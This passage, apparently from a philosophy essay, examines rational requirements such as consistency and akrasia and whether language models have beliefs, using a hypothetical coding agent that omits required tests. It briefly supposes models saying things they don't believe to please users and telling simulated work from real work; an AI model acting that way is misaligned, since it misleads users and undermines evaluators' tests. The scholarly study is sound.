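A wide-scope test has its own weakness, which is that an agent can pass it because its attitudes have nothing to do with one another. Risberg and Fogal (2025), in *Coherence and Incoherence*, argue that such attitudes avoid clashing without being coherent in any positive sense. An agent that believed only that Paris is in France and intended only to rename a file would pass every wide-scope test in the table, and its record would look as good as that of an agent whose plans and beliefs supported one another throughout.

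### Requirements at a time and over time

The formulas so far don't specify when the thinker must have each attitude. A synchronic requirement concerns attitudes at a single time. For example, if Ava believes at noon that she ought to do something, she must intend at noon to do it. A diachronic requirement links attitudes at different times, so a belief at noon might require an intention by one o'clock.

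The main argument for diachronic requirements is that thinking takes time. Suppose the coding agent has just written that the tests must pass and is three steps into writing its plan. It doesn't yet intend to run the tests, but it may be about to add that step. The agent would fail a synchronic test at that moment, which seems too harsh. Some philosophers also argue that only diachronic requirements can guide reasoning, because a thinker who discovers a conflict can only change what she thinks next.

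Nobody has found a principled deadline. How long a thinker may reasonably take depends on her abilities and on the problem. A tester could wait for the agent to finish its plan, or allow it 500 more words, but any such limit is partly arbitrary.

Diachronic requirements also fit badly with wide scope. Suppose rationality requires the agent either not to believe at noon that it ought to run the tests, or to intend at one o'clock to run them. An agent that held this belief at noon can't change that by one o'clock, so only the intention will satisfy the requirement, even if the agent learned at half past twelve that a colleague had already run the tests. The requirement has in effect become narrow-scope. Philosophers have proposed more complicated versions, but they disagree about whether any of them avoids this problem without becoming a synchronic requirement.

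For most of the requirements in the table, a synchronic test that lets the agent finish thinking seems the better choice. This test needs evidence that the agent has both attitudes at the same time. If the agent wrote on line 10 that the tests must pass and finished its plan on line 400, the early sentence is still in its context, but that doesn't show the agent still believes it. The tester could ask the agent about the tests and the plan together at the end.

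Some requirements can only be diachronic, such as persistence of intention, which caused trouble for Heinzelmann's dieter. Rules for revising beliefs are more controversial, and some philosophers deny that there are any diachronic requirements on belief.

### Requirements on attitudes and on reasoning

Most philosophers take requirements to govern states, such as having a belief or lacking an intention. Kolodny argues that they instead govern processes, such as forming, keeping or dropping an attitude. He thinks only process requirements can guide a thinker's responses, and that a complete list of them would make state requirements unnecessary. Critics reply that reasons for belief guide people even though they are reasons to be in a state. They also doubt that process requirements can cover every kind of incoherence.

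Wishful thinking is the best evidence that there are at least some process requirements. A man can want his team to win and believe that it will without either state being irrational or the two being in conflict. But if he believes it because he wants it, the way he reached the belief is faulty.

Suppose the coding agent makes the third repair, resolving the clash by deciding that the tests aren't needed after all. It might have found a note saying that they cover a feature the company has removed, or it might have dropped the belief because the tests were missing from its plan. Its final attitudes could be the same either way, so it would pass a state test in both cases. It should fail a process test if it reasoned backwards from its plan, but the tester must find out what caused the change. Comparing the agent's attitudes at two times won't reveal the cause, and its written chain of thought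 may not be accurate. State tests are therefore much easier to run, though they miss faults like this one.

### Exceptions a tester must allow for

Inconsistent beliefs may not seem irrational if the inconsistency is too hard to detect. Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. If it contradicted the axioms of arithmetic, but only a very long proof could show this, a person who believed both would not seem irrational. People can also miss an inconsistency because they don't know a fact. Fink's example is someone who believes that Batman is a hero and that Bruce Wayne is not, unaware that they are the same man.

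One response is to restrict the requirement to inconsistencies that the thinker recognises. Fink's condition is broader because it requires only that the thinker be able to infer the contradiction. A tester could check whether a language model meets this condition by giving it the statements in a fresh conversation and asking whether they can all be true. If the model can't tell, its inconsistent answers elsewhere are better evidence of limited ability than of irrationality.

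Closure needs a different restriction, because every belief has infinitely many trivial consequences. The belief that it is raining entails that it is raining or the moon is cheese, that it is raining or the moon is chalk, and so on, and nobody should clutter their mind with these. Broome restricts the requirement to consequences the thinker cares about, and others restrict it to those she is attending to. A tester should therefore ask the model about a consequence before counting a missing belief as a failure.

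#### Evidence about one's evidence

Evidence can also mislead people about what their other evidence supports, as in the case of the doctor and her colleague. Fogal gives a practical version in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*. You have decisive reason to finish an overdue paper, but a trusted advisor with an excellent record recommends a holiday. Her advice might justify your believing that you should go, even though your reasons still favour finishing the paper. If you responded correctly to all your reasons, you would be akratic, because you would finish the paper while believing that you should go on holiday. Some philosophers conclude that akrasia can be rational, but Worsnip would still call it incoherent.

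*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) points out that developers can build the rule against epistemic akrasia into an agent, for example as a veto that discards any conclusion the agent judges unsupported. In the paper's worked example, the veto would discard 57 well-founded conclusions. Integrating the agent's self-assessment with the process that keeps or drops conclusions also removes the akrasia, and it preserves all 57. A self-assessment that approved every conclusion the agent kept would also remove the akrasia, but it could never catch a mistake.

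#### Mistaken views about rationality

Dialetheists think that some contradictions are true. A dialetheist who believes both that the sentence "This sentence is false" is true and that it isn't seems less irrational than someone who contradicts herself because she has lost track of her beliefs. Lasonen-Aarnio warns that this concession is hard to limit. If believing that a contradiction is acceptable makes it coherent to accept it, a suitable belief could excuse any incoherence. Developers could then get a model to pass every test of coherence by convincing it that coherence doesn't matter.

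Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point*, takes the opposite view, that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves mistakes of rationality. Fink takes a position in between. He excuses only people who justifiably believe that the contradiction is true or doesn't follow, and he expects very few philosophers to qualify. This seems a sensible line for a tester to draw, since merely saying that contradictions are fine wouldn't earn an exemption.

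#### The preface paradox

An author believes every claim in her book, but she writes in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. She knows her beliefs can't all be true, yet she seems reasonable.

Suppose the book makes 100 claims and she has a credence of 0.99 in each. Suppose also that the claims are independent, so that the truth of some makes no difference to the probability of the others. The probability that all of them are true is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times:

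0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

She should therefore have a credence of about 0.63 that at least one claim is false. With 459 claims, that figure rises to 0.99, and she should be as confident that the book contains a mistake as she is of any single claim in it. Her outright beliefs are inconsistent, although her credences obey the laws of probability. Some philosophers see a conflict between coherence and responding to evidence, while Worsnip argues that the author's beliefs aren't structurally irrational.

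A language model that answers 459 factual questions and adds that it sometimes makes mistakes is in much the same position. At least one proposition in an inconsistent set of *n* must be false, so the average credence in them can't exceed (*n* − 1)/*n* without breaking the laws of probability. This limit rises with the size of the set, from 0.5 for a pair of contradictory beliefs to about 0.67 for Ali's three and about 0.99 for the author's 100 claims plus her preface. Testers can reasonably treat an inconsistency between two or three confident beliefs as a failure and be much more lenient about large sets.

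Intentions may allow similar exceptions. In a case from Michael Bratman, a man plays two video games, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the machines are linked so that he can't hit both. Bratman denies that the man intends to hit either target, because he would then have to intend to hit both. Fogal thinks it more plausible that the man has inconsistent intentions and is still rational. An AI agent that tries two fixes in parallel, knowing that only one can go into the release, would raise the same question.

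### Alternatives to strict rules

Because there are so many exceptions, some philosophers doubt that coherence is a matter of following rules. Broome (2007) points out in *Requirements* that "rationality requires" is ambiguous. It can state a condition for being rational, or a rule that has rationality as its source, much as the law is the source of legal requirements. Fogal accepts that there are conditions for being fully rational, but he rejects strict rules that make people irrational *because* they break them.

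One of his examples, from John Brunero, is Jack, who believes that he ought to punish his daughter. Jack also believes that he lacks sufficient evidence for this, but he knows he can't give up the belief. If he decides not to punish her, he is akratic. But his fault seems to lie in the belief, and ignoring that belief is a sensible way to cope. An evaluator who failed Jack on the enkratic requirement would correctly conclude that he isn't fully rational, but for the wrong reason.

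Fogal replaces rules with pressure, which comes in degrees. Believing *p* and believing that *p* implies *q* puts pressure on a thinker to believe *q*, but other attitudes can outweigh or weaken that pressure, such as a belief that someone has slipped her a drug that impairs her reasoning. The pressure's strength depends partly on how confident she is. As a rough guide, Fogal suggests imagining that her existing attitudes were fully justified and asking how much they would then justify the new one.

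This account explains why both sides of the debate about scope are partly right. Suppose Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but has never considered whether he can fly. These beliefs put pressure on him only to believe that he can, as a narrow-scope requirement would suggest. If he is already just as confident that he can't fly, each pair of beliefs puts pressure on the third, and coherence requires only that he give up one of the three, as on the wide-scope view. Similarly, a coding agent that has overlooked the tests is under pressure to plan them, whereas one that has firmly decided against them could revise any of the attitudes involved.

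One could instead keep the rules and add "other things being equal". Fogal replies that whatever makes other things equal would then provide the real explanation. But his own account is harder to turn into a test, because it gives no scale for weighing pressures. A tester would have to judge how strongly one attitude supports another, so the test would lose some of the simplicity that made structural tests attractive.

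Lasonen-Aarnio explains incoherence by bad dispositions. An employer might secretly test a candidate for a lifeguard job in a very realistic simulation. If he sees a swimmer showing the classic signs of drowning and does nothing, the employer shouldn't hire him, even though he had no real reason to jump in because nobody was drowning. People can't feasibly be disposed to respond to real emergencies but ignore perfect imitations, so whatever made him stand still in the simulation would do the same at a real pool.

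She argues that beliefs work similarly. Falsely believing that you ought to do something feels like having a conclusive reason to do it. An akratic person whose belief is false may do nothing she ought not to do, but her disposition would also lead her to ignore genuine reasons. This view also covers irrationality that breaks none of the usual rules. For example, Al believes that the *New York Times* reported something and that there is no reason to distrust the report, yet he doesn't believe what it reported. He hasn't contradicted himself, but he seems irrational in much the same way.

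On this approach, an evaluator should run many variants of a scenario, because a single answer is weak evidence of a disposition. But the argument depends on what is feasible for humans. A language model that could tell simulated work from real work might have the selective disposition that a lifeguard can't have, in which case its failures in simulations would be weaker evidence of what it does elsewhere.

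Fink keeps general conditions for incoherence but looks for what unites them. He proposes that attitudes are incoherent when holding them makes it impossible for them all to succeed. A belief succeeds only if it is true, and an intention only if the thinker carries it out, so two contradictory beliefs can't both succeed, and neither can two contradictory intentions.

For means-end coherence, the reasoning takes a few more steps. Suppose the coding agent intends to release the app and believes that it will do so only if it intends to run the tests, which it doesn't:

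1. If its intention succeeds, it releases the app.
2. If its belief is also true, it releases the app only if it intends to run the tests.
3. So if both succeed, it intends to run the tests.
4. But it doesn't intend to run the tests, so they can't both succeed.

A program could carry out this kind of check once someone had listed the attitudes and their conditions of success, but agreeing on those conditions is difficult. To explain akrasia, Fink has to say that a belief that one ought to do something fully succeeds only if one does it whenever one really ought to. The encyclopedia notes that such a belief can be true even if the person never acts on it, so it isn't obvious that akratic attitudes can't all succeed. Fink's account also counts the modest author as irrational, because she can easily see that her beliefs can't all be true, unless she has a justified belief that excuses the contradiction.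 A model that answered 459 questions well and said it made occasional mistakes would fail the check for the same reason.

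## Deciding whether the requirements apply

If the coding agent has no beliefs or intentions, its plan can't violate any of these requirements, whatever it leaves out. Philosophers disagree about how to tell whether a system has beliefs and intentions. Some look at its history to see what training shaped its internal states to do. Others look at its behaviour, because they think a system must be at least roughly rational to have any beliefs.

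### The aim of belief

Hofweber and colleagues think one argument that language models have beliefs is too simple. The argument is that ChatGPT knows that Paris is the capital of France, and anyone who knows something believes it, so ChatGPT has at least one belief. They object that people can learn things from objects that know nothing. A dictionary carries information about the world, and tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but neither has beliefs.

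They grant, for the sake of argument, that a language model has internal states that represent the world. They then ask whether any of those states are beliefs. Imagining is also a way of representing the world, and there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't. Believing it would be a mistake, even if the belief gave you more confidence in the kitchen. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief, or, as philosophers often put it, belief aims at truth. From here their argument runs roughly as follows:

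1. A state is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, so that being false is enough to make it defective.
2. The task for which training shapes a model sets the standard of correctness for the model's internal states.
3. Pre-training shapes a model only to predict how its training text continues.
4. So no state of a base model is a belief, and the model is arational.
5. Developers can also fine-tune a model to be truthful, connect it to the world through perception, or train it on text they selected for its truth. Truth can then become a standard for the model's states, and some of them can be beliefs.
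6. Contradictory beliefs can't all meet this standard.
7. So the requirement of consistency applies to the beliefs of such a model.

The conclusion about base models holds even if the model builds a detailed picture of the world to predict text. Suppose most of its training text repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. A state that represents the wall as visible will help the model predict such text, so the state serves its function even though it is false.

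Each of the three remedies gives the model's states another function. When human raters reward truthful answers, training favours states that contribute to truthfulness. A camera can make the model's states depend on what is in front of the camera, much as our beliefs depend on what we see. Training on true text gives the states another function only if the developers chose the text because it is true, since the argument concerns what the states are supposed to do.

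The argument also explains why it would be odd to demand consistency from a base model. Text on the internet is full of contradictions, and a model that learned it well would reproduce them. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts.

Hofweber and colleagues, who also define credences for a model from its next-token probabilities, extend the argument to probabilism. They use a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 that it is raining and also 0.6 that it is not. One way to measure its inaccuracy, the Brier score, is to take the gap between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one), square the gaps and add them up. If it is raining, the score is

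(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52

and it is the same if it is not raining. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would score 0.50 either way, so they are closer to the truth whatever the weather. Joyce proved that any credences that break the laws of probability have a rival like this, which obeys those laws and is more accurate in every possible case. A system that aims at truth therefore falls short by its own standard if its credences are incoherent.

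### What the training rewards

Hofweber and colleagues raise a doubt about their own argument. Raters reward the answers they believe to be true, so a rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reward a model for saying so. They point out that perception raises a similar question about people, since our eyes may show us only how things appear. The comparison is fair if raters make only occasional mistakes, since a child can learn to aim for correct sums from a teacher who sometimes marks a wrong one right.

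Training with raters is less reassuring when they can't check an answer at all. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that developers can reward true answers only to questions about things they can observe, and that a model they train this way may still be dishonest in other situations. An answer is honest if it matches what the system believes, whether or not the belief is true. The reward depends on the answer, so it shapes the model's internal states only to the extent that they produce the answer.

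The claim that the training task sets the standard of correctness is harder to defend. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) discusses teleosemantics, the view that what a mental state represents depends on its function, which depends on why a selection process favoured it. Toads have perceptual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. Natural selection favoured these states only because they helped toads survive and reproduce, but their function is still to track such objects. Similarly, a model might predict a physics textbook better if it represented some physics, so training it to predict text could select for states that track the world.

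Hofweber and colleagues would reply that truth is then only a means to prediction. But this reply causes trouble for their view of fine-tuned models, because reinforcement learning shapes a model to earn reward, and telling the truth is a means to that too. If a means can set a state's standard of correctness, some base models may have beliefs, and if it can't, fine-tuning for truthfulness may not produce them.

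They could answer that developers *intend* their fine-tuned models to be truthful. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) mentions the possibility that designers' intentions assign functions to some artificial systems. But then two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they had beliefs, because one company selected its text for truth and another got true text by luck. Anyone who agrees with Broome that rationality is an intrinsic property of the mind will find that hard to accept.

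*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) draws a much stronger conclusion from how models learn. It argues that because developers train language models "from start to finish" to predict tokens, any beliefs the models had would be about statistical correlations between tokens. The paper contrasts the models with Sita, who is asked a question that mentions Jackson Heights and NYU. She interprets it using her beliefs about what these names refer to, such as that Jackson Heights is a neighbourhood in Queens, and she answers because she wants to reply sincerely.

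Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to conclude from a model's training on token prediction that it only predicts tokens. Fine-tuning optimises models for other things, and a learning task doesn't fully describe what the trained system does. This seems right, especially for a model trained with rewards for writing programs that work. Even if models did only predict tokens, that wouldn't show that they are arational. A model that believed both that "France" usually follows a certain phrase and that it usually doesn't would still have inconsistent beliefs, though they would be about words.

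### Answers that a program can check

The worry about raters doesn't arise when the reward for mathematics or code depends on an automatic check. A model that outputs 408 for 17 × 24 gets the reward whether or not anyone likes the answer. On the truth-aim argument, there is a stronger case for attributing beliefs about arithmetic and code to these models than to models that learned only from human ratings.

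It is unclear whether a model that aims at truth in one subject does so in others. A program can check an answer in arithmetic but not an explanation of the First World War, so a model might aim at truth in arithmetic and at approval in history. An evaluator could then apply the requirement of consistency to what the coding agent writes about the app but not to its political opinions. This division would be hard to maintain if the same internal states contributed to both.

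The check also usually covers only the final answer. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of a model's chain of thought can have surprisingly little to do with whether the answer is right, and that some models do even better after training on nonsensical chains. Rewarding correct answers may therefore not make truth the standard for every step. If the coding agent contradicts itself in its chain of thought but writes a working program, the contradiction may not be a clash between beliefs.

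Checks during training also differ from checks during use. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes the influence of past corrections, which a model can inherit from its training, from a live route by which new facts can correct it. Once training ends, a model without tools can be corrected by new facts only if someone puts them in its context. A coding agent can run its program, read the error message and fix the mistake. Reynolds attributes this ability to the model and tools together, and treats it as separate from having states with content. His account is not a theory of belief, but it suggests that the test log does for the coding agent some of what a camera would do in Hofweber and colleagues' argument. It also suggests that the evaluator should ask about the whole agent, not just the model inside it.

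### Must a thinker be rational?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, reach a sceptical conclusion from a claim about thinkers in general. Their argument is short:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The standard here is substantive, because being rational means responding correctly to one's evidence. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) counts a thinker as rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference as correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it arrives at.

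Stoljar and Zhang think ChatGPT would not meet this standard because it would be reasoning from beliefs about statistical patterns among words. Drawing a conclusion about France from these beliefs would confuse words with the things they stand for. If its conclusions were also about words, its inferences might be correct, but it would be thinking only about words.

This part of the argument seems weak, because patterns among words can be evidence about the world. If almost every text that names the capital of France names Paris, that is a very good reason to believe that Paris is the capital. So even a system whose premises were all about text could have support for conclusions about the world.

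One of Stoljar and Zhang's premises is that a thinker must be rational. They don't present this as a necessary truth, and they allow for the ordinary biases that psychologists find in people. They ask us to imagine a supposed thinker whose beliefs never support its conclusions. They believe it would be better to say that this individual isn't a thinker than to say that it is such an irrational one.

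Gottlieb and colleagues reply that anything irrational thinks, because it makes incorrect inferences, and making inferences, even incorrect ones, is a way of thinking. A maths teacher who finds a bad inference in a student's work doesn't conclude that the student made no inference.

Very different theories of inference agree that a bad inference is still an inference. For Paul Boghossian, people who infer must take their premises to support their conclusion, but they can be wrong about this. For Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, an inference follows a formal rule built into the mind, but the rule could be a bad one. Cameron Buckner's theory is less demanding and lets an animal infer by recognising that a situation resembles earlier ones. Some lions, for example, have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. On this view, a lioness who misjudges the depth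 of the sand has still made an inference, though she may get kicked in the head.

These examples show that a bad inference is still an inference, but not that something could make only bad inferences. The teacher can see that the student is reasoning partly because the rest of the work makes sense. If every line were unrelated to the one before it, she might doubt that the student was reasoning at all. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's theory seems to allow a mind built entirely on bad rules, so anyone who accepts it has grounds to side with Gottlieb and colleagues. Someone who thinks that beliefs can exist only against a background of reasonable ones will side with Stoljar and Zhang.

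### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues suggest that if language models such as ChatGPT think, they probably do so only by association, which would make them arational thinkers rather than irrational ones.

Suppose you eat lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, and then vomit. Afterwards the smell makes you feel sick. Learning that someone had poisoned the fish won't help, because reasons don't dislodge an association. What can weaken it is extinction, which means meeting the smell repeatedly without the sickness, or counterconditioning, which means pairing the smell with something of the opposite value. The authors turn this into a test. If only extinction or counterconditioning can directly change a transition between two thoughts, and reasons can't, the transition is probably associative. They then consider four ways of changing what a model does:

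| Method | Example | Verdict of Gottlieb and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| More pre-training | A model that always follows "sleep" with "furiously" trains on Wikipedia and loses the habit | Extinction |
| Fine-tuning on human ratings | Low ratings stop a model from telling users "that's a stupid question" | Counterconditioning |
| Changing a setting, such as how randomly the system picks tokens | The answers to "Where is Paris?" become more varied | Not a direct change to the transition |
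| Chatting | A user tells the model that Baltimore is not in Texas | Not a change through reasons |

Chatting is the difficult case, because models certainly appear to respond to reasons in conversation. They can also pick up new patterns. Given that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, a model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it. A model's standing beliefs would be in its weights, which chatting doesn't change, so nothing a user writes can become a belief the model acts on.

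This reply leaves out occurrent beliefs, which, on Chalmers's picture, would appear in the network's activity rather than its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count occurrent judgements as thoughts. If a user tells the coding agent that the tests have moved to another folder, and the agent looks there for the rest of the session, something in the network's activity carries that information.

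Goldstein and Levinstein consider an argument that AI models have no beliefs, which they build from the work of the philosopher Grace Helton. Helton holds that you have a belief only if you are obliged to change it in response to strong counter-evidence, and that you are obliged to do only what you can do. Models that couldn't learn after training would therefore have no beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do update within a conversation, and that although they forget the update later, people forget things too. They accept that the unchanging states in a model's weights might not be subject to rational obligations.

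Some research on the internal workings of networks also counts against the view that they work purely by association. Millière and Buckner describe a network that learned to follow chains of variable assignments in small symbolic programs. It developed a general procedure that worked for any of the variables, whereas an association links particular contents. The evidence for models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. They can form a general procedure for syllogisms, but what they have learned about the world can override it when the two conflict. Similarly, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable.

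Some rational requirements could still apply to models even if models think only by association. Requirements on *reasoning* would not, because there would be no reasoning for them to govern. But someone who forms contradictory beliefs by association still has contradictory beliefs, and most philosophers take the requirement of consistency to apply to the beliefs themselves.

### Coherence as a condition of having attitudes

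Interpretationism is the best-known defence of the idea that thinkers are by nature rational. On this view, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour, whatever its internal states are like. Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett all defended views of this kind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, distinguish two versions. On the version they draw from Lewis and Davidson, having a mind consists in being interpretable against a background of rationality and truth. On Dennett's, attributing mental states is justified as long as it is a powerful way of predicting behaviour.

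Interpretation needs some coherence. If a woman takes an umbrella, we might say that she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. This explains what she does only if her attitudes roughly fit together. If she might also believe that it won't rain, or never intend to do what she thinks would keep her dry, the same belief and desire would be consistent with leaving the umbrella at home, so attributing them to her would explain nothing.

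*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to actual models, asking whether an observer could predict and interpret a model's different outputs by attributing a single underlying state of belief to it. Early models may not have behaved coherently enough for this to be useful, but highly capable ones do, which is good evidence of belief by Dennett's standard. The paper concedes that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Hofweber and colleagues would presumably want to know how the developers trained the models.

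Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about beliefs and desires, though they think the evidence that models represent the world is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. A simple program could use the activity inside the network to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered this activity to change how the network represented a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Later work suggests that the model relies more on many narrow rules than on a few simple principles, so its representation of the board may be less tidy than it first seemed.

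To have beliefs and desires, a system must also act in ways that they explain. Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence of this in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. After playing the responder, an early version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as the proposer. Coding agents are better evidence because they break a large task into parts, run tests and try again when a plan fails. However, their goals come from the user's instructions, they often start each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour may reflect several competing influences from training and prompts.

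The most serious worry for Goldstein and Levinstein is instability, since a small change in a question's wording can produce very different behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each session may create a separate agent, so that the one playing chess today is not the one that wrote poetry yesterday. Or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and not always say what it believes.

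Both replies make it harder for an evaluator to establish that a model has contradictory beliefs. Treating each session as a separate agent is reasonable, because the context is different, but an evaluator who posited a new agent after every contradiction could excuse anything. If models often say things they don't believe, contradictory answers are poor evidence of contradictory beliefs. Some failures may also have causes other than irrationality. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that models struggled to count the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens, not as individual letters. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether ChatGPT has beliefs and desires remains an open question, which seems fair.

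### Too incoherent to be irrational

If having beliefs requires some coherence, a system could be too incoherent to be irrational. A program that answers yes or no at random, when asked whether the app is safe and then whether it is unsafe, will give the same answer to both half the time. A system with beliefs that contradicted itself so often would be badly irrational, but this program has no beliefs, so it is arational, like the toaster.

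Suppose a series of models, each a little less consistent than the last, ends with the random program. At first, each model seems more irrational than the one before. At some point the models stop having beliefs, and from then on they break no requirements. An evaluator who counted only violations would therefore give the random program a perfect score.

Interpretationists can soften this result. The change from irrational to arational may be gradual, so that some models have beliefs only to a degree. It may also be local, so that a model has beliefs about code, where its answers are coherent, but not about wine, where they aren't. And having beliefs must require much less than perfect coherence. Otherwise people wouldn't have beliefs, and neither would any language model if Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, is right that next-word predictors are bound to make incoherent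 predictions about the world.

The truth-aim argument largely avoids the puzzle. A heart that pumps badly is still a heart, because its function is to pump. Similarly, a state whose function is to be true could be a belief even if it conflicted with many others. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness could therefore have beliefs and still be extremely irrational. But an evaluator would have to know what training gave the states their function, and companies often don't disclose those details.

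Worsnip's account of incoherence in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) suggests a different way to decide whether the requirements apply. He holds that attitudes are incoherent when it is part of their nature that anyone who has them all is disposed to give up at least one once she is fully aware of having them. People often have contradictory beliefs that they never consider together. But if someone said she believed both that the shop was open and that it was not, and saw no need to change her mind, we would wonder whether she really believed both.

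On this view, a thinker must have some tendency towards coherence to have attitudes at all, but there is no limit on how many of those attitudes can clash. A person could have thousands of inconsistent beliefs and still be subject to the requirement, as long as she tends to revise them when she sees the conflict. The random program has no such tendency. This condition seems more useful to an evaluator than a minimum consistency score, because it separates evidence that a requirement applies from evidence that the system satisfies it.

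To try this on the coding agent, the evaluator could ask it to review its statement that the tests must pass alongside its eleven-step plan. If it usually revises either, that is some evidence that it has the attitudes its words suggest, and therefore that its original plan was irrational. If it repeats both across many versions of the scenario, it probably never had those attitudes together. But developers also train models to go along with their users, so the agent might change its plan merely because someone asked for a review. The evaluator should therefore also give it some statements and plans that don't conflict, and see whether it leaves them unchanged.

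## Finding out what a model believes

An evaluator who grants that the coding agent has beliefs must still find out what they are. She must also decide whose beliefs to look for, because thousands of conversations can run on the same trained model at once, each with its own instructions and files.

### The model, the conversation and the character

Goldstein distinguishes the agent of the model, which would keep its beliefs across all of the model's conversations, from the agent of the context, which exists for only one conversation. Goldstein also mentions a proposal by Shanahan and colleagues (2023) that a chatbot is a role-playing device that takes on different characters in different contexts.

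A single conversation can contain more than one character. If a user asks for a debate between an astronomer and a flat-earther, the model writes contradictory statements, but neither character has contradicted itself. The same character can also appear in many conversations. A company might open every conversation with a system prompt describing a cautious engineer named Sam, and an evaluator could then ask what Sam believes across all of them.

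The way the evaluator asks her questions affects which of these she tests. Suppose that A and B can't both happen, and she asks for the probabilities of A, B, and "A or B". If she asks each question in a fresh conversation, the model has no record of its other answers, so any agreement among them must come from its weights or from instructions that the conversations share. If she asks all three in one conversation, the first two answers are in the context when the model gives the third. Goldstein points out that a very powerful model, having already answered 30% for A and 40% for B, could be certain that the only possible answer for "A or B" is 70%. Coherent answers in one conversation therefore show that the model can stay consistent with what it has already written, but it may have had no settled view before it started answering.

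Goldstein compares such a model to a person who bets incoherently unless she remembers her earlier bets. Her first bets may give her coherent beliefs, or her beliefs may stay incoherent while her memory of the bets overrides them. The evaluator could get some evidence about which is true of the model by changing the order of the questions. If the model answers 70% for "A or B" when that question comes last but 30% when it comes first, the early answers are probably determining the later ones.

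Which subject to assess depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The coding agent read the crash reports and wrote its plan in one session, so the complaint that its attitudes clash is about that session. A company deciding whether to use the same model for thousands of releases will care more about what stays the same across sessions.

### Asking for a stated probability

The simplest way to measure a model's belief is to ask it, "How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the app will crash today?" This works on any model, requires no access to its internals, and lets the model think before it answers. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* reports evidence from October 2025 that language models can introspect on their internal states, which gives some reason to expect an informative answer.

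Researchers who use models as forecasters ask in this way, usually in separate conversations. In a prompt that Goldstein quotes, Halawi and colleagues (2024) told a model that it was an expert "superforecaster" and must always give a number between 0 and 1. If it couldn't answer, it was to give the base rate, which is how often such events usually happen. This is a sensible way to get good forecasts but a poor way to measure belief, because the prompt sets up a character and produces a number even if the model has no view.

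A stated probability also consists of tokens, which the system picks because they are likely to come next. Goldstein shows how this can produce incoherent answers from a coherent starting point. Suppose the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about A and B:

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
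| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each row is coherent. But if the model always gives its most likely answer, it will answer 30% for A and 40% for B, following hypothesis 1. For "A or B" it will answer 30%, because hypotheses 2 and 3 both give that number and have a combined probability of 0.6. A person with the same uncertainty would average over the hypotheses. She would give A 0.4 × 30% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 21%, and by the same method she would give B 25% and "A or B" 46%, which is the sum of the two.

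An evaluator can partly correct for this by letting the system sample and asking each question many times. In this example, the answers for A would average 21%. But this only works if the spread of the model's answers reflects its uncertainty about the event and not, say, uncertainty about what the user wants to read.

A model's stated probabilities may be insincere. Economists can pay people in a way that rewards honesty. A person announces a probability *x* that an event will happen, then receives 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it does and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Suppose her real credence is 0.7. If she announces 0.7, she can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 dollars. If she exaggerates and announces 0.9, she can expect only 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 0.75 dollars. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this won't work on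 a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. Developers could use a similar formula as a reward in training. That would encourage the model to announce accurate probabilities, but those probabilities might not guide the rest of its behavior.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues propose to get credences from next-token probabilities instead. Their method, the Minimal Assent Connection, starts from the probability that the model answers "yes" to the question "Is it the case that *p*?" That number alone would be too low, because the model might also assent with "yeah" or "indeed". They therefore add up the probabilities of all the assenting answers to get as(*p*), and of all the dissenting answers, such as "no" and "never", to get ds(*p*). The model's credence in *p* is then

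cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

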